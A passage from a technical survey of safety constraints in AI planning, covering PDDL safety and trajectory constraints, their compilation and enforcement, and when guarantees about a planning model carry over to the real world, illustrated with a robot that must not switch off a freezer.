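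The planner handles restore constraints in a second phase, after it has found a plan that achieves the goal and respects every dont-disturb constraint. It adds a cleanup goal for each condition the plan disturbed, and drops any cleanup goal it cannot achieve. A cleanup action can make a new mess, as when wiping the counter drops crumbs on a clean floor, so the planner applies the violation test to these actions as well.

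Under restore(freezer-on), this procedure can fail even when a tidy plan exists. The first phase ignores tidiness, so it may choose the route through B. Because the robot has no way to switch the freezer back on, the second phase abandons the cleanup goal and the freezer stays off, although the route through D and E would have left it on. Reconsidering the first phase after each failure would solve this problem, but could mean searching through every way of achieving the goal. Weld and Etzioni recognise the problem but report that it did not arise in the cases they investigated. They attribute this partly to the fact that most actions in kitchens and on computers are reversible.

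### The assumptions behind the method

Weld and Etzioni explicitly assume that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that it is the only cause of change, and that its actions are indivisible and have completely predictable effects. Their model contains only atomic facts and no axioms relating them, which avoids the ramification problem but means that each action's description must list the changes to every predicate the action affects. They call this requirement unpalatable, though standard. In their example, a description of moving block A off block B must state separately that A is no longer on B and that B is now clear, although the second fact follows from the first.

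The violation test checks only the effects listed in a command's description. On Unix, moving a file to a name that another file already has normally replaces the other file. If the description of the move command lists only the moved file's new location, no listed effect conflicts with the softbot's constraint. The test returns "false" for each effect, and the planner adds the command without repair, even when it destroys the only copy of a thesis.

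Even a complete description of the command would not help if somebody else changed the files. Suppose the softbot copies paper.tex to tape, the user revises the file for an hour, and the softbot then deletes it. In the model, written-to-tape(paper.tex) is still true, but the tape holds the old version. The vocabulary has no fluent for whether a backup is current, so the constraint cannot distinguish the two versions.

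Weld and Etzioni give the most weight to the open question of how to weaken "the assumptions of a static world and complete information". They do not mention the lists of effects separately, although they may intend "complete information" to cover them.

They also discuss the second half of Asimov's law, under which a robot must prevent harm that it did not cause. One could give each constraint an extra argument naming whose actions it covers, so that the agent would also guard against violations by a particular user, or by everyone. But the agent does not know what other people are trying to achieve, so it might tidy up while they are still working. With incomplete information, it might also refuse useful work and spend all its time checking whether something dangerous was happening somewhere.

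### Safety constraints in the first PDDL, and their removal

Weld was on the committee that wrote the PDDL manual of 1998, which grew out of the manual for an earlier planner, UCPOP. Ghallab and colleagues included safety constraints as an optional feature of the language and took over the example of the tape:

```
(:safety
  (forall (?f)
    (or (file ?f) (written-to-tape ?f))))
```

However, a dont-disturb constraint applies after every action, whereas the PDDL manual allows a plan if none of the safety constraints is false at its end. A plan may violate a constraint along the way if it makes the constraint true again before finishing. If B contained a switch for restarting the freezer, a :safety constraint would allow the robot to take the short route and press the switch on the way. dont-disturb(freezer-on) would still forbid that route. A :safety constraint therefore works like restore,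 except that the goal does not override it.

The manual is less clear about constraints that are false from the start. Under its rule about the end of the plan, if a constraint required all files to be protected, a file that was readable throughout would disqualify the plan. A few lines later, the manual says that the agent need not make safety constraints true and only has to avoid new violations. This is probably the intended reading, since it follows Weld and Etzioni's treatment of the same case.

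Neither of the manual's two definitions of a solution mentions safety constraints. One requires that the agent can carry out the actions in order, that the goal is true afterwards and that the plan follows any prescribed breakdown into subtasks. The other, for the program that checks solutions, lists similar conditions, so a checker built to that description would accept a plan that left the freezer off.

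The manual does let modellers use the :open-world flag to declare that some parts of a model are incomplete. With this flag, the planner in the freezer problem could no longer determine whether the long route was safe, because there might be a cable in D. The manual rules out plans that end with a safety constraint false, but it does not specify what to do when the planner cannot determine whether the constraint is true.

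Another option lets a modeller mark an action as usable only as part of a larger procedure. This signals that the listed preconditions are incomplete but that the action is known to work in that procedure. No flag in the manual turns persistence off, so modellers have no similar option for missing effects. They can declare that there may be unlisted cables, but not that opening a door may have an unlisted effect on the freezer.

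PDDL's axioms reduced the risk of forgetting an indirect effect. They define derived predicates in terms of basic ones, and actions may change only the basic ones directly. An axiom that derives freezer-on from the state of the plug would serve the same purpose as a causal relationship between the two. The manual combines axioms with the closed-world assumption, so a derived predicate is false when the planner cannot prove it. A further flag, :true-negation, gives "not" its ordinary logical meaning, but the manual warns that it then becomes hard to understand how actions and axioms interact. For instance, if P and Q together imply R and an action makes R false, it is unclear whether P or Q must also become false.

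Safety constraints did not last long in PDDL. *Subset of PDDL for the AIPS2000 Planning Competition* (Bacchus, 2000) defined a smaller language for the field's second competition, without safety constraints, axioms or the :open-world flag. It keeps the closed-world assumption and requires each problem to list all its objects. The International Planning Competition's *PDDL papers*, an official history of the language, explains that the subset left out many features the competition had not used. Every later version of PDDL builds on this subset rather than on the 1998 language.

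Modellers could still write a safety rule into the preconditions of individual actions, for example by forbidding any move into a room with the cable in it. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found six well-known benchmark domains with such rules in their preconditions and effects, including an elevator domain that restricts which passengers may ride together. Anyone who later adds an action to such a model has to remember to include the rule in that action.

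In 2004, PDDL 2.2 brought back axioms as derived predicates and introduced timed initial literals, which are facts that become true or false at a fixed time whatever the agent does. With these, the owner could tell the planner about a power cut scheduled for two o'clock, but not about a cleaner who might come at any time. The official history does not record the :open-world flag returning. *Expressivity of Planning with Horn Description Logic Ontologies* (Borgwardt, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) still describes standard planning languages as closed-world. It handles open-world constraints by combining planning with an ontology, a set of logical statements about concepts and their relations, and then translating the result back into PDDL.

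### Trajectory constraints in PDDL3

Constraints on whole plans returned with PDDL3, which Gerevini and Long introduced in a 2005 technical report for the fifth competition, held the following year. In *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, Gerevini and Long (2006) were mainly interested in plan quality, such as whether a delivery company uses all its aircraft. But they let modellers put constraints in a domain description as well as in individual problems, because some constraints "might be seen as safety conditions". Every valid plan must respect such conditions even though they are not physical limits, as with legal requirements and operating procedures.

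The main operators describe a trajectory *s*₀, …, *s*ₙ as follows:

| Constraint | Condition on the trajectory |
|---|---|
| always φ | φ is true in every state |
| sometime φ | φ is true in at least one state |
| at-most-once φ | the states in which φ is true form at most one unbroken run |
| sometime-before φ ψ | if φ is true in *sᵢ*, then ψ is true in some earlier state |
| sometime-after φ ψ | if φ is true in *sᵢ*, then ψ is true in *sᵢ* or in some later state |

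Other operators add deadlines and time windows. For example, always-within can require a rover to reach its charging point within ten time units whenever its energy drops below five. Gerevini and Long thought it would be useful to let constraints refer to actions as well, but limited them to conditions on states in this version.

The choice of operator matters for safety. An owner who wants the generator to run before the robot cuts the mains might write:

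```
(sometime-before (not (mains-on)) (generator-running))
```

But this requires only that the generator was running in some earlier state. If the model also has an action for stopping the generator, a plan that starts it, stops it and then cuts the mains satisfies the constraint. The owner should instead require that either the mains or the generator always be on:

```
(always (or (mains-on) (generator-running)))
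```

The always operator is also stricter than the constraints of the 1990s:

| Constraint | States it applies to | If it is false at the start | If it conflicts with the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| dont-disturb | every state after an action | the agent need not repair it | the constraint wins |
| restore | the last state | the agent need not repair it | the goal wins |
| :safety in PDDL 1.2 | the last state | probably the same, but the manual is unclear | the constraint wins |
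| always in PDDL3 | every state, including the first | no valid plan exists | no valid plan exists |

A user who already had one readable file could impose `dont-disturb` on all files and still get a plan. With `always`, the same rule would make every problem unsolvable until somebody protected that file.

Gerevini and Long define the meaning of PDDL3's constraint operators for formulas over the predicates of the planning problem, together with equality and numerical comparisons, so a constraint can use only what the model already contains. An owner whose model has no fluent for the state of the food cannot write "the food always stays frozen". The owner could make the constraint legal by adding a predicate food-frozen and making it true at the start, but this alone would not protect the food. As long as no action's description mentions food-frozen, it stays true throughout every plan, so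 every plan satisfies the constraint, including one that switches off the freezer.

Even a short constraint can rely on several assumptions at once, as in one of Gerevini and Long's own examples, which requires that a fragile block never have anything above it:

```
(always (forall (?b - block)
          (implies (fragile ?b) (clear ?b))))
```

Here "forall" depends on domain closure, "fragile" on the closed-world assumption, and "clear" on complete lists of effects. For example, if nobody recorded that a block is made of glass, the planner may stack other blocks on it.

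PDDL3 also has soft constraints, called preferences, which a plan may violate in exchange for a penalty. Suppose "always freezer-on" is a preference with a penalty of 10, each minute of travel adds 1, and the long route takes fifteen minutes more than the short one. The plan with the lower total then switches off the freezer. The penalty also does not depend on how long the violation lasts, so restarting the freezer does not reduce it. Gerevini and Long show how to prevent such trade-offs by scoring time as 1 − 1/*t*, where *t* is the plan's duration. For plans that last at least one time unit, this score stays below 1, so no saving of time can outweigh a violation with a penalty of 1. For a safety rule, a hard constraint is simpler and does not require anyone to choose the right weights.

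### How planners enforce the constraints

The simplest way to enforce an always constraint is to prune the search. The planner works forwards from the initial state and discards every state that violates the constraint, so in the freezer problem it never continues from a state in which the robot has entered B.

The main alternative is compilation, which translates the problem into one without constraints so that an ordinary planner can solve it. Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues (2021), in *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away*, do this with a compiler called TCORE. It uses regression, as in the situation calculus, to work out what must be true before an action if the constraint is to hold afterwards. For "always freezer-on" and a move from *x* to *y*, the result is:

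R(freezer-on, move(*x*, *y*)) = freezer-on ∧ ¬cable-in(*y*)

This is the right-hand side of the successor state axiom for freezer-on, applied to a single action. TCORE adds it to the preconditions of each move and then removes the constraint. In the compiled problem, the robot therefore cannot enter B, and the planner has no separate safety rule to follow.

TCORE derives the added precondition entirely from the effects that the modeller listed. It adds nothing when regression leaves a constraint's formula unchanged, as happens for any action whose description includes no effect on the freezer. TCORE therefore adds no check for an action whose effect on the freezer the modeller left out.

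For constraints that concern the past, TCORE adds facts that record the history of the plan. For the sometime-before constraint on the generator, it adds a fact that becomes true when the generator first runs and then stays true, and it makes this fact a precondition for cutting the mains. Bonassi and colleagues prove that the compiled problem has a solution exactly when the original one does. The proof relates two versions of a model, so any error in the original carries over to the compiled version.

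Testing TCORE required new problems, because the 2006 competition problems chosen for the test contained only preferences. Good plans were collected for these problems, and the preferences that each plan satisfied were turned into hard constraints, which gave 416 new problems. With half an hour for each problem, a standard planner using TCORE solved 311. An older compiler that represents constraints as automata reached 235, and OPTIC, the best of the planners that handle constraints directly, reached 228. TCORE did badly in one domain, where it solved 22 of 98 problems. Before it can start, it has to write out each action for every combination of objects, a step called grounding, and it did not finish this step in several of these problems.

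Steinmetz and colleagues found that other forms of compilation did much worse than pruning. They studied avoid conditions, which are formulas that must be false in every state. Of 573 solvable problems, plain pruning solved 271, adding the negated condition to every action's preconditions solved 43, and two other compilations solved 93 and 152. Many of the conditions were large formulas, and converting them into the form the planner needs can make them exponentially larger. These results do not contradict those for TCORE, which was not among the compilations tested and ran on different problems.

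Pruning has its own weakness, because it acts only when the planner reaches a forbidden state. If the robot can enter a wing with a hundred rooms whose only exit towards its goal leads through B, the planner may search every room before it runs out of options. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore identify traps, sets of states from which every path to the goal passes through a forbidden state, and prune the search as soon as it enters one. This made little difference on solvable problems, of which the best trap methods solved 279, but it helped to prove that a problem had no safe plan. On 290 unsolvable problems, the number of proofs rose from 83 with plain pruning to 139 with traps.

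More recent work has reduced the computation needed for grounding. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) presents two compilers that add conditions to general action descriptions such as move(*x*, *y*) without first writing out every instance. LiftedTCORE uses a more general form of regression, while LCC makes the constraint itself a precondition of every action. In the freezer problem, LCC would let the planner consider moving the robot into B, but no action could follow, because freezer-on would be false. Since no ordinary action follows the final state, a special last action checks it.

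On 280 new problems, the planner solved 246 with LCC, 238 with LiftedTCORE and 245 with TCORE. The new compilers, LCC and LiftedTCORE, made little difference to the number of problems solved, but their output was far smaller. LCC produced an average of eight actions per problem, while TCORE averaged about 21,000 and reached a maximum of 411,000. A person can read through eight actions to look for a missing effect, and Mantenoglou and colleagues mention easier debugging as an advantage. However, TCORE performed best on an older set of problems with hundreds of constraints.

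*When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) extends compilation to robots that must plan both their tasks and their physical movements. Planners for these robots use streams, procedures that generate new values, such as grasps and paths, during planning. For a fixed domain and automata of limited size, the computation needed for compilation grows linearly with the number of constraints. The method also remained competitive with the earlier compilers on six published PDDL3 tasks without streams, with up to 128 constraints. Most of the time went into grounding the actions rather than handling the added constraints.

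## When a guarantee about the model holds in the world

Pruning and compilation both guarantee that the constraint is true in every state the planner's model predicts. A short proof shows when it is also true in every state the building actually enters.

### The transfer proof

An abstraction map *f* assigns to each state of the world the model state that describes it. In the freezer problem, *f*(*w*) is the set of facts, out of the eleven, that are true in world state *w*. It contains freezer-on if the freezer is running, and cable-in(B) if the cable lies on the floor of B. The map omits everything else about *w*, such as the temperature in the kitchen and the colour of the walls. It records what the modeller means by the symbols, and is not part of the planner's input.

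Suppose a planner computes the trajectory *s*₀, …, *s*ₙ for the plan *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ. When the robot carries out the plan, the world passes through *w*₀, …, *w*ₙ, where *wᵢ* is its state just after action *aᵢ*. The proof needs three conditions:

- Correct start: the initial state describes the world truly, so *f*(*w*₀) = *s*₀.
- Correct effects: if an action's precondition holds, the robot can carry out the action, and as long as nobody interferes, the described state changes as the model predicts. That is, if action *a* takes the world from *w* to *w*′, then *f*(*w*′) = γ(*f*(*w*), *a*).
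- No outside changes: only the robot's actions change the described state.

The claim is that *f*(*wᵢ*) = *sᵢ* for every *i*. For *i* = 0, this is the condition of a correct start. Now suppose it holds for some *i*. The planner has checked that the precondition of *aᵢ₊₁* is true in *sᵢ*, so it is true in the world as well, and the robot can carry out the action. Because the effects are correct and nothing else changes the described state,

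*f*(*wᵢ₊₁*) = γ(*f*(*wᵢ*), *aᵢ₊₁*) = γ(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ₊₁*) = *sᵢ₊₁*

By induction, each model state *sᵢ* is the image of the real state *wᵢ*. If freezer-on belongs to every *sᵢ*, the real freezer is running in every *wᵢ*. PDDL3's constraints on the order of events also hold in the world if they hold in the model, because they depend only on which formulas are true in which states.

The three conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A robot with a bad model can be lucky.

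Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024), in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, prove a more general result about a coarse and a detailed description of the same agent. A single coarse action may stand for a program of detailed ones. In their example of a shipment travelling from a warehouse to a café, the coarse action "deliver" stands for unloading the shipment and then getting a signature, and the coarse fluent "delivered" means "unloaded and signed".

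A coarse theory is a sound abstraction of a detailed one if every model of the detailed theory has a matching model of the coarse theory. This holds exactly when the detailed theory implies the translations of the coarse theory's initial facts, preconditions and successor state axioms. If the abstraction is sound and a coarse plan provably achieves some condition, the detailed theory implies that some detailed version of the plan achieves the translated condition.

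These requirements are close to the three conditions above, but a logician can check them by proof because both levels are theories. The building is not a theory, so checking whether it behaves as even the most detailed description implies requires observation.

On route A in the shipment example, the truck drives from the warehouse to L1 and then to L2. The coarse model has one action for both drives and no state between them. The safety constraint "the shipment is never at L1" is therefore true in every coarse state, although the shipment passes through L1.

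The states *w*₀, …, *w*ₙ are snapshots too. If the robot knocked the freezer's plug out and pushed it back in during a single move, every snapshot would show a running freezer. To rule out such cases, the modeller has to know that, during an action, the described state is always either the old one or the new one.

### The vocabulary limit

Even when all three conditions hold, the guarantee covers only what the map preserves. If two real trajectories *w*₀, …, *w*ₙ and *v*₀, …, *v*ₙ have the same image, so that *f*(*wᵢ*) = *f*(*vᵢ*) for every *i*, then they satisfy the same state constraints. This is because a state constraint is a condition on the sequence of model states, and both trajectories map to the same sequence.

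If a harmful trajectory and a harmless one have the same image in the model, no state constraint can rule out the first and permit the second. For example, two houses may both match the freezer model when only one of them has the unlisted cellar freezer with its cable across D. The long route ruins the food in that cellar and does no damage in the other house. Because the route has the same image in both houses, a constraint that rejected it in one would also reject it in the other.

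Only adding a fluent would help, because the model could then distinguish states of the world that it now represents identically. A better description of the actions would not help, since the model is already correct in both houses, in the sense that every fact it can represent is true at the start and changes as predicted.

Control engineers have a similar result for controllers that receive only a coarse reading of a machine's state. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, introduced the relation that has to hold between the machine and its abstraction. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) explains that when this relation holds, a controller that keeps the abstraction inside a safe set *X* will, when connected to the machine through the map *H*, keep the machine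 inside *H*⁻¹(*X*), the set of all real states that *H* sends into *X*. If two real states look the same to the controller, this set contains either both or neither.

Planning gives a modeller little reason to refine the map. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez show in *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning* that symbols able to represent the preconditions and effects of an agent's actions are necessary and sufficient for planning. In the freezer problem, neither the preconditions nor the goal mention the freezer, so a vocabulary containing only the robot's position would be enough to find a route to C. A modeller who tested that vocabulary on such tasks would probably never notice that anything was missing.

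### Five defects in the freezer model

Each row of the table adds one defect to the correct freezer model. In the last row, the owner cares about the food, adds a fluent food-safe that is true at the start, and writes "always food-safe" instead of "always freezer-on".

| Defect | Plan | Certificate | What really happens | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move has no listed effect on the freezer | A, B, C | always freezer-on | the freezer goes off in B | correct effects |
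| The model has no fluent freezer-on | none until the owner drops the constraint, then A, B, C | none about the freezer | the freezer goes off in B | none |
| The initial state omits cable-in(B) | A, B, C | always freezer-on | the freezer goes off in B | correct start |
| After planning, a person moves the cable from B to D | A, D, E, C | always freezer-on | the freezer goes off in D | no outside changes |
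| No action has a listed effect on food-safe | A, B, C | always food-safe | the freezer goes off in B and the food thaws | correct effects, once the food thaws |

The person moves the cable before the robot leaves A, so the short route is now safe and the long route, which the planner chose as the safer one, is dangerous.

If the food takes six hours to thaw and the robot reaches C in ten minutes, the food is safe in all three states. The certificate is then true, but the owner still loses the food after the plan ends, when the "always" constraint no longer applies. The owner could add the effect "not food-safe" to any move that switches off the freezer. This effect would be inaccurate, since the food is still frozen at that moment, but it would make the planner take the long route.

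Without the fluent freezer-on, all three conditions hold. The model describes the positions of the robot and the cable correctly, and the transfer proof goes through without saying anything about the freezer. The owner can no longer write "always freezer-on". But an owner who understands how the harm comes about could still write:

```
(always (forall (?x - room)
          (not (and (robot-at ?x) (cable-in ?x)))))
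```

This rules out the short route without mentioning the freezer. It works because the map preserves the positions of the robot and the cable, which determine whether the freezer goes off. If the model also lacked the fluent cable-in, a visit to B with the cable on the floor would have the same image as a visit without it there. The owner could then only forbid all visits to B or allow them all.

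The missing fluent produces an error message, but only if somebody tries to write the constraint. The other four defects produce no error message, and the planner returns a plan and a certificate as usual.

Ordinary tests of a model can also miss such defects. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) describes a procedure for correcting planning models written by a language model. It takes plans that are valid in a correct reference model and runs them in the new one. An error occurs if an action is not applicable or the final state does not satisfy the goal.

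If the reference plan for the freezer problem were the long route, a model without the effect on the freezer would pass, because every move is applicable and the robot arrives in C. Plans known to be good can expose a model that forbids too much, but they are much worse at exposing one that permits too much. For that, the tester has to check that the model predicts the damage from a plan known to be bad, such as the short route.

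### How much of the model has to be correct

The transfer proof assumes that the model is right about every fluent it contains, but a single constraint needs less. The constraint "always freezer-on" depends on freezer-on, the fluents in the conditions of effects on it, the fluents in the conditions of effects on those, and so on. Entering a room switches off the freezer if the cable is in that room, and nothing affects the cable, so the constraint depends only on freezer-on and the five cable facts.

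The induction works when restricted to this set. Let *f*′(*w*) contain only the facts of *f*(*w*) that are in the set. How a move changes these facts depends only on the move and on the set itself, so if they are correct at the start and change as predicted, they are correct after every step. A model could be wrong about the robot's position and still be right about the freezer, as long as the robot enters D whenever it carries out move(A, D) and does not enter B on the way.

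A guarantee about one particular plan depends on even less of the model being true. Regression for the long route yielded four initial facts: the freezer is on, and there is no cable in D, E or C. If the owner has recorded the cable in B but it is really coiled up in A, the certificate is still true. The guarantee also depends on three statements about effects, one for each move: the freezer stays on if there is no cable in the room ahead.

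Those are three instances of the frame axiom for freezer-on. An owner can test them by emptying the freezer and sending the robot along the route, although a single trip may miss an occasional fault.

So a safety constraint requires a complete account of what affects the freezer, but not a complete description of the world, and critics of planning sometimes overstate what it demands. Omissions from that account are dangerous because the procedure for finding the relevant fluents follows only the influences that the modeller has listed. It would correctly classify the colour of the walls as irrelevant to the constraint, but it would also wrongly classify the door with the faulty fuse as irrelevant if the modeller had left out its effect on the freezer.

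### Models that allow too many outcomes

The modeller does not have to know exactly what an action will do, either. Suppose the model gives a set Γ(*s*, *a*) of possible outcomes for each action instead of a single one, and that the true outcome is always among them:

*f*(*wᵢ₊₁*) ∈ Γ(*f*(*wᵢ*), *aᵢ₊₁*)

If the true initial state is also among those the model allows, the same induction shows that the image of the real trajectory is one of the trajectories the model allows. A planner that checks "always freezer-on" on all of them has therefore checked it on the real one. This holds no matter how many outcomes in the model never happen.

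This idea comes from model checking, the automatic verification of programs and circuits. Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, use it to verify systems too large to examine state by state, including a circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states. In their definition, an abstract system approximates a real one if every real initial state maps to an abstract initial state and every real transition maps to an abstract transition. They prove that any formula about all paths that is true in the abstract system is true in the real one. A formula that fails in the abstract system can still be true in the real one, because the path that violates it may exist only in the abstraction.

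They also define exact approximations, for which truth carries over in both directions, but report that in their experience these allow very little simplification. Banihashemi and colleagues' sound abstractions also require the paired models to match in both directions, which is more than an "always" constraint needs.

Clarke and colleagues used coarse maps to verify a program that multiplies 16-bit numbers. They replaced one factor and the result by their remainders on division by 5, then by 7, 9, 11 and 32. A single remainder does not determine the result, but all five together do, because the product of the divisors, 110,880, is larger than the number of possible results. The verification took just under thirty minutes, while checking the same formulas on the full program was impractical.

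But a program that always reported an overflow would have passed this check, because the size of a product can't be worked out from the remainders of the two numbers being multiplied. Clarke and colleagues therefore used a second map, which keeps only the approximate size of each number, to check that the program reports an overflow in the right cases.

In the freezer problem, an owner who suspects the door between E and C could write that the freezer *may* go off when the robot uses that door. This is true whether or not the fuse is faulty, so the planner correctly refuses where it might otherwise have issued a false certificate. It now rejects the long route because one possible outcome violates the constraint, and it rejects the short route as before, which leaves no plan. If the fuse turns out to be fine, the robot stayed in A unnecessarily.

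The planner refuses more often as the model includes more of what could really happen. If a person may move the cable at any time, every move might switch off the freezer, and the planner cannot certify any way of leaving A. To get useful plans, the modeller has to rule some outcomes out, for example by assuming that nobody touches the cable while the robot is moving. The completeness assumption is now weaker, because the list of outcomes may include some that cannot happen, but it must still include every outcome that can.

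This requirement is easier to meet for a program than for a household, because a program's text determines everything the program can do and no such text exists for a household. Clarke and colleagues derive the abstract system from the program's text by a method that provably keeps every transition.

Over-approximation also protects only some constraints. Because the abstract system has extra behaviour, a path in it may not exist in the real system, and Clarke and colleagues note that freedom from deadlock needs a separate proof. If the model allows the robot to pass through a door that is really locked, the robot will get stuck in D. "Always freezer-on" is still true at that point, because if it holds throughout a trajectory, it also holds in every part of that trajectory. But a constraint that the robot must eventually restart a backup generator may never be satisfied.

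### Forbidding an action without naming the harm

Gerevini and Long limited PDDL3's constraints to conditions on states. Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala (2022), in *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL*, add constraints on the actions themselves. These refer to actions by name, so whoever writes them does not need to know how the model represents states. In their notation, a ban on entering B would look like this:

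always ∀*x* . ¬move(*x*, B)

Constraints on action names can distinguish between plans that constraints on states cannot. Bonassi and colleagues give an example with two actions that have different preconditions but the same effect. Both preconditions are true at the start, so two plans that differ only in which action they use pass through the same states. A constraint on action names can accept one plan and reject the other.

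Their compiler enforces a ban by removing the forbidden actions from the problem before planning begins. They tested the method by using bans as hints for planners, such as forbidding one of two trucks to drive when a single truck could do the job. A standard planner solved 152 of 160 problems with the hints and 135 without them. This is evidence that the constraints take little computation to enforce, but the tests did not involve safety.

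The ban on B keeps the freezer on despite four of the defects in the table: the effect on the freezer is missing, the fluent freezer-on is missing, the initial state omits the cable, or food-safe has no link to the freezer. Each of these would otherwise have let the robot into B, but the ban makes it take the long route. The ban fails only when a person moves the cable into D, because it then forces the robot onto the one route that switches the freezer off.

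The ban sacrifices generality because the owner, rather than the planner, has to predict that entering B is harmful. It also stays in force after the owner has tidied the cable away, and if B were the only way to C, the robot could never get there. The planner cannot work out when the ban has become pointless, because nothing in the model connects the ban with the freezer.

The vocabulary limit also partly applies to the ban, because two executions with the same action names and the same model states get the same verdict. If room B has a safe path along its wall, but the model has only one action for entering the room, the owner cannot permit the path and forbid the rest of the room.

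A ban on actions also covers only the actions it names. If the modeller later adds an action push-chair(*x*, *y*), in which the robot follows the chair into the next room, the robot can enter B without using move. The state constraint "always not robot-at(B)" would also cover the new action, if the action's description includes the robot's change of position. When the model has a fluent for the place to avoid, the state constraint is probably better.

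### What verifying a domain model checks

Engineers who build planning systems for spacecraft and other critical uses verify their domain models before relying on them. The usual methods check whether the model satisfies a given property, not whether it matches the world.

*Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) examines whether every plan that leads from an initial state *s*₀ to a goal *g* in a domain model *D* satisfies a safety property *p*. One way to find out is to use a planner to search for a plan that reaches *g* and violates *p*. If an exhaustive search finds none, every plan that reaches *g* from *s*₀ in *D* satisfies *p*. A model checker can also verify this if it stops exploring each path when the path reaches *g*.

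Shrinah and Eder use a benchmark about cave divers, who use up one tank of oxygen for each swim and each photograph. The property they check is that a diver is never underwater away from the entrance without a full tank within reach. When they left the goal open, the tools found a counterexample in which a diver prepares a single tank, swims to the first location and drowns there. A planner would never return this sequence, because it achieves nothing. When the goal was only to take the photograph, the tools found a counterexample in which the diver takes it and then drowns. With the full goal, which includes returning to the surface, neither tool found a counterexample.

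Shrinah and Eder argue that the irrelevant counterexamples do harm because designers may restrict a model to remove behaviour that no planner would produce. Their remedy limits each result to one goal, one initial state and planners that never add superfluous steps. If the diver's instructions change halfway through the dive, both the initial state and the goal are new, so the result no longer applies. They also say they did not verify the translation of the model into the model checker's language.

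They warn that a domain model may be "inconsistent, incomplete, or inaccurate", and may then lead to unsafe plans with catastrophic results. Their method finds the errors that let some plan violate the property inside the model. If a strong current made a swim use two tanks, the search would still count one, as the model specifies.

In the freezer example, the method can make an incorrect model look safer than the correct one. Suppose an engineer leaves out the constraint and asks whether every plan for reaching C keeps the freezer on. For the correct model, the search returns the short route as a counterexample. For the model in which the move action has no effect on the freezer, it finds no counterexample, and the engineer concludes that every plan is safe. A counterexample is useful because somebody can look at the plan and judge whether it would do damage. If the search finds none, the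 domain may be safe, or the model may be missing an effect.

### Checking the conditions while the robot moves

Nobody can prove in advance that the world will behave as the model predicts, so some researchers check at each step whether it does. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) states that any model "necessarily deviates from the real system at least to some extent". It therefore supplements its proofs with ModelPlex, a method that derives a run-time test from a verified model. The robot regularly applies the test to its sensor readings and commands, and if they do not fit the model, it takes a fail-safe action such as stopping.

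*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines such a test. It takes two successive states and returns "true" only if the model allows the step from the first to the second, which is the condition *f*(*wᵢ₊₁*) ∈ Γ(*f*(*wᵢ*), *aᵢ₊₁*) for a single step. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), most of the safety proof is complete before the machine starts, and the measurements supply the parts that connect the proof to reality.

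How much this helps depends on whether the deviation comes before the harm. If the robot can see from the doorway that the cable is now in D, it can detect the mismatch with the model while the freezer is still running and stop in time. With the faulty fuse, the only deviation is that the freezer has gone off. A test derived from a model without freezer-on would still detect the moved cable, because that model includes the cable's position. But it would return "true" after the fuse had tripped, because it doesn't check the freezer.

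## Planning with incomplete information and incomplete models

The transfer proof assumes a true initial state, correct effects and no outside changes, and it covers only facts for which the model has a fluent. A household rarely meets all these conditions, so researchers since the 1970s have built planning systems that require less. Most relax only one of the conditions.

### Recording where a list is complete

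Weld and Etzioni assumed that the softbot started with complete information. This is unrealistic on a large computer, because no program begins by reading every directory. In the same year, *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) described XII, a planner for the softbot that does not make the closed-world assumption.

XII keeps two databases. One contains the facts the softbot knows, including facts it knows to be false. The other contains local closed-world statements, written LCW(Φ), which record where the first database is complete. LCW(Φ) means that for every substitution θ, if Φθ is true in the world, then Φθ is in the database of facts. To find out whether a fact is true, the softbot looks it up in the first database. If there is no entry, it checks whether a local closed-world statement covers the fact. If one does, the fact is false; otherwise it is unknown.

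For example, the Unix command `ls -a` lists all the files in a directory. After running it in /tex, the softbot records each file listed and a statement that the list is complete. If foo is not on the list, the softbot can conclude that foo is not in /tex, without storing a negative fact for each of the infinitely many possible names.

In the same way, a robot in the freezer problem could record that it has searched D, which would distinguish a room without a cable from one that nobody has checked.

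Actions can destroy this kind of knowledge. Suppose the softbot knows the length of every file in /papers and then compresses one of them. It no longer knows that file's length, so XII withdraws the statement that the softbot knows all the lengths. Moving a new file into the directory can have the same result, but moving a file out cannot, because the softbot still knows the lengths of the files that remain.

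XII withdraws the statement only because the description of the compress command lists "the length becomes unknown" as an effect. If the modeller left this effect out, the softbot would go on using the old length. Golden and colleagues drop the assumption of complete initial facts but still require the modeller to specify every effect. They also assume that what the softbot knows is correct and that no hidden outside event changes it, although the softbot itself relaxes this by giving its beliefs expiry times.

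Local closed-world statements also let a planner reliably achieve goals about "every" object of some kind without assuming domain closure. If the goal is to print every file in /papers, XII plans to run `ls -a` first and then print each file it finds.

Golden and colleagues tested the softbot on 22 file-handling problems, nine of which had no solution. With local closed-world statements, it executed 55 steps and finished every problem. Without them, it executed 724 steps and ran out of time on eight problems, because it could not determine when further searching was pointless.

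Looking for information can itself do harm. Golden and colleagues mention the story "The lady, or the tiger?", in which a man can find out what is behind a door only by opening it, and opening the wrong door kills him. A robot that has to enter D to see whether the cable is there has the same problem, because entering switches the freezer off.

Later methods made open-world reasoning more general. *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption* (Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas) presents a sound and complete inference method that includes the earlier one as a special case. *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* (Babaian and Schmolze, 2006) allows the set of all objects to be unknown or infinite, but still assumes that actions are deterministic.

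### Plans that work in every possible state

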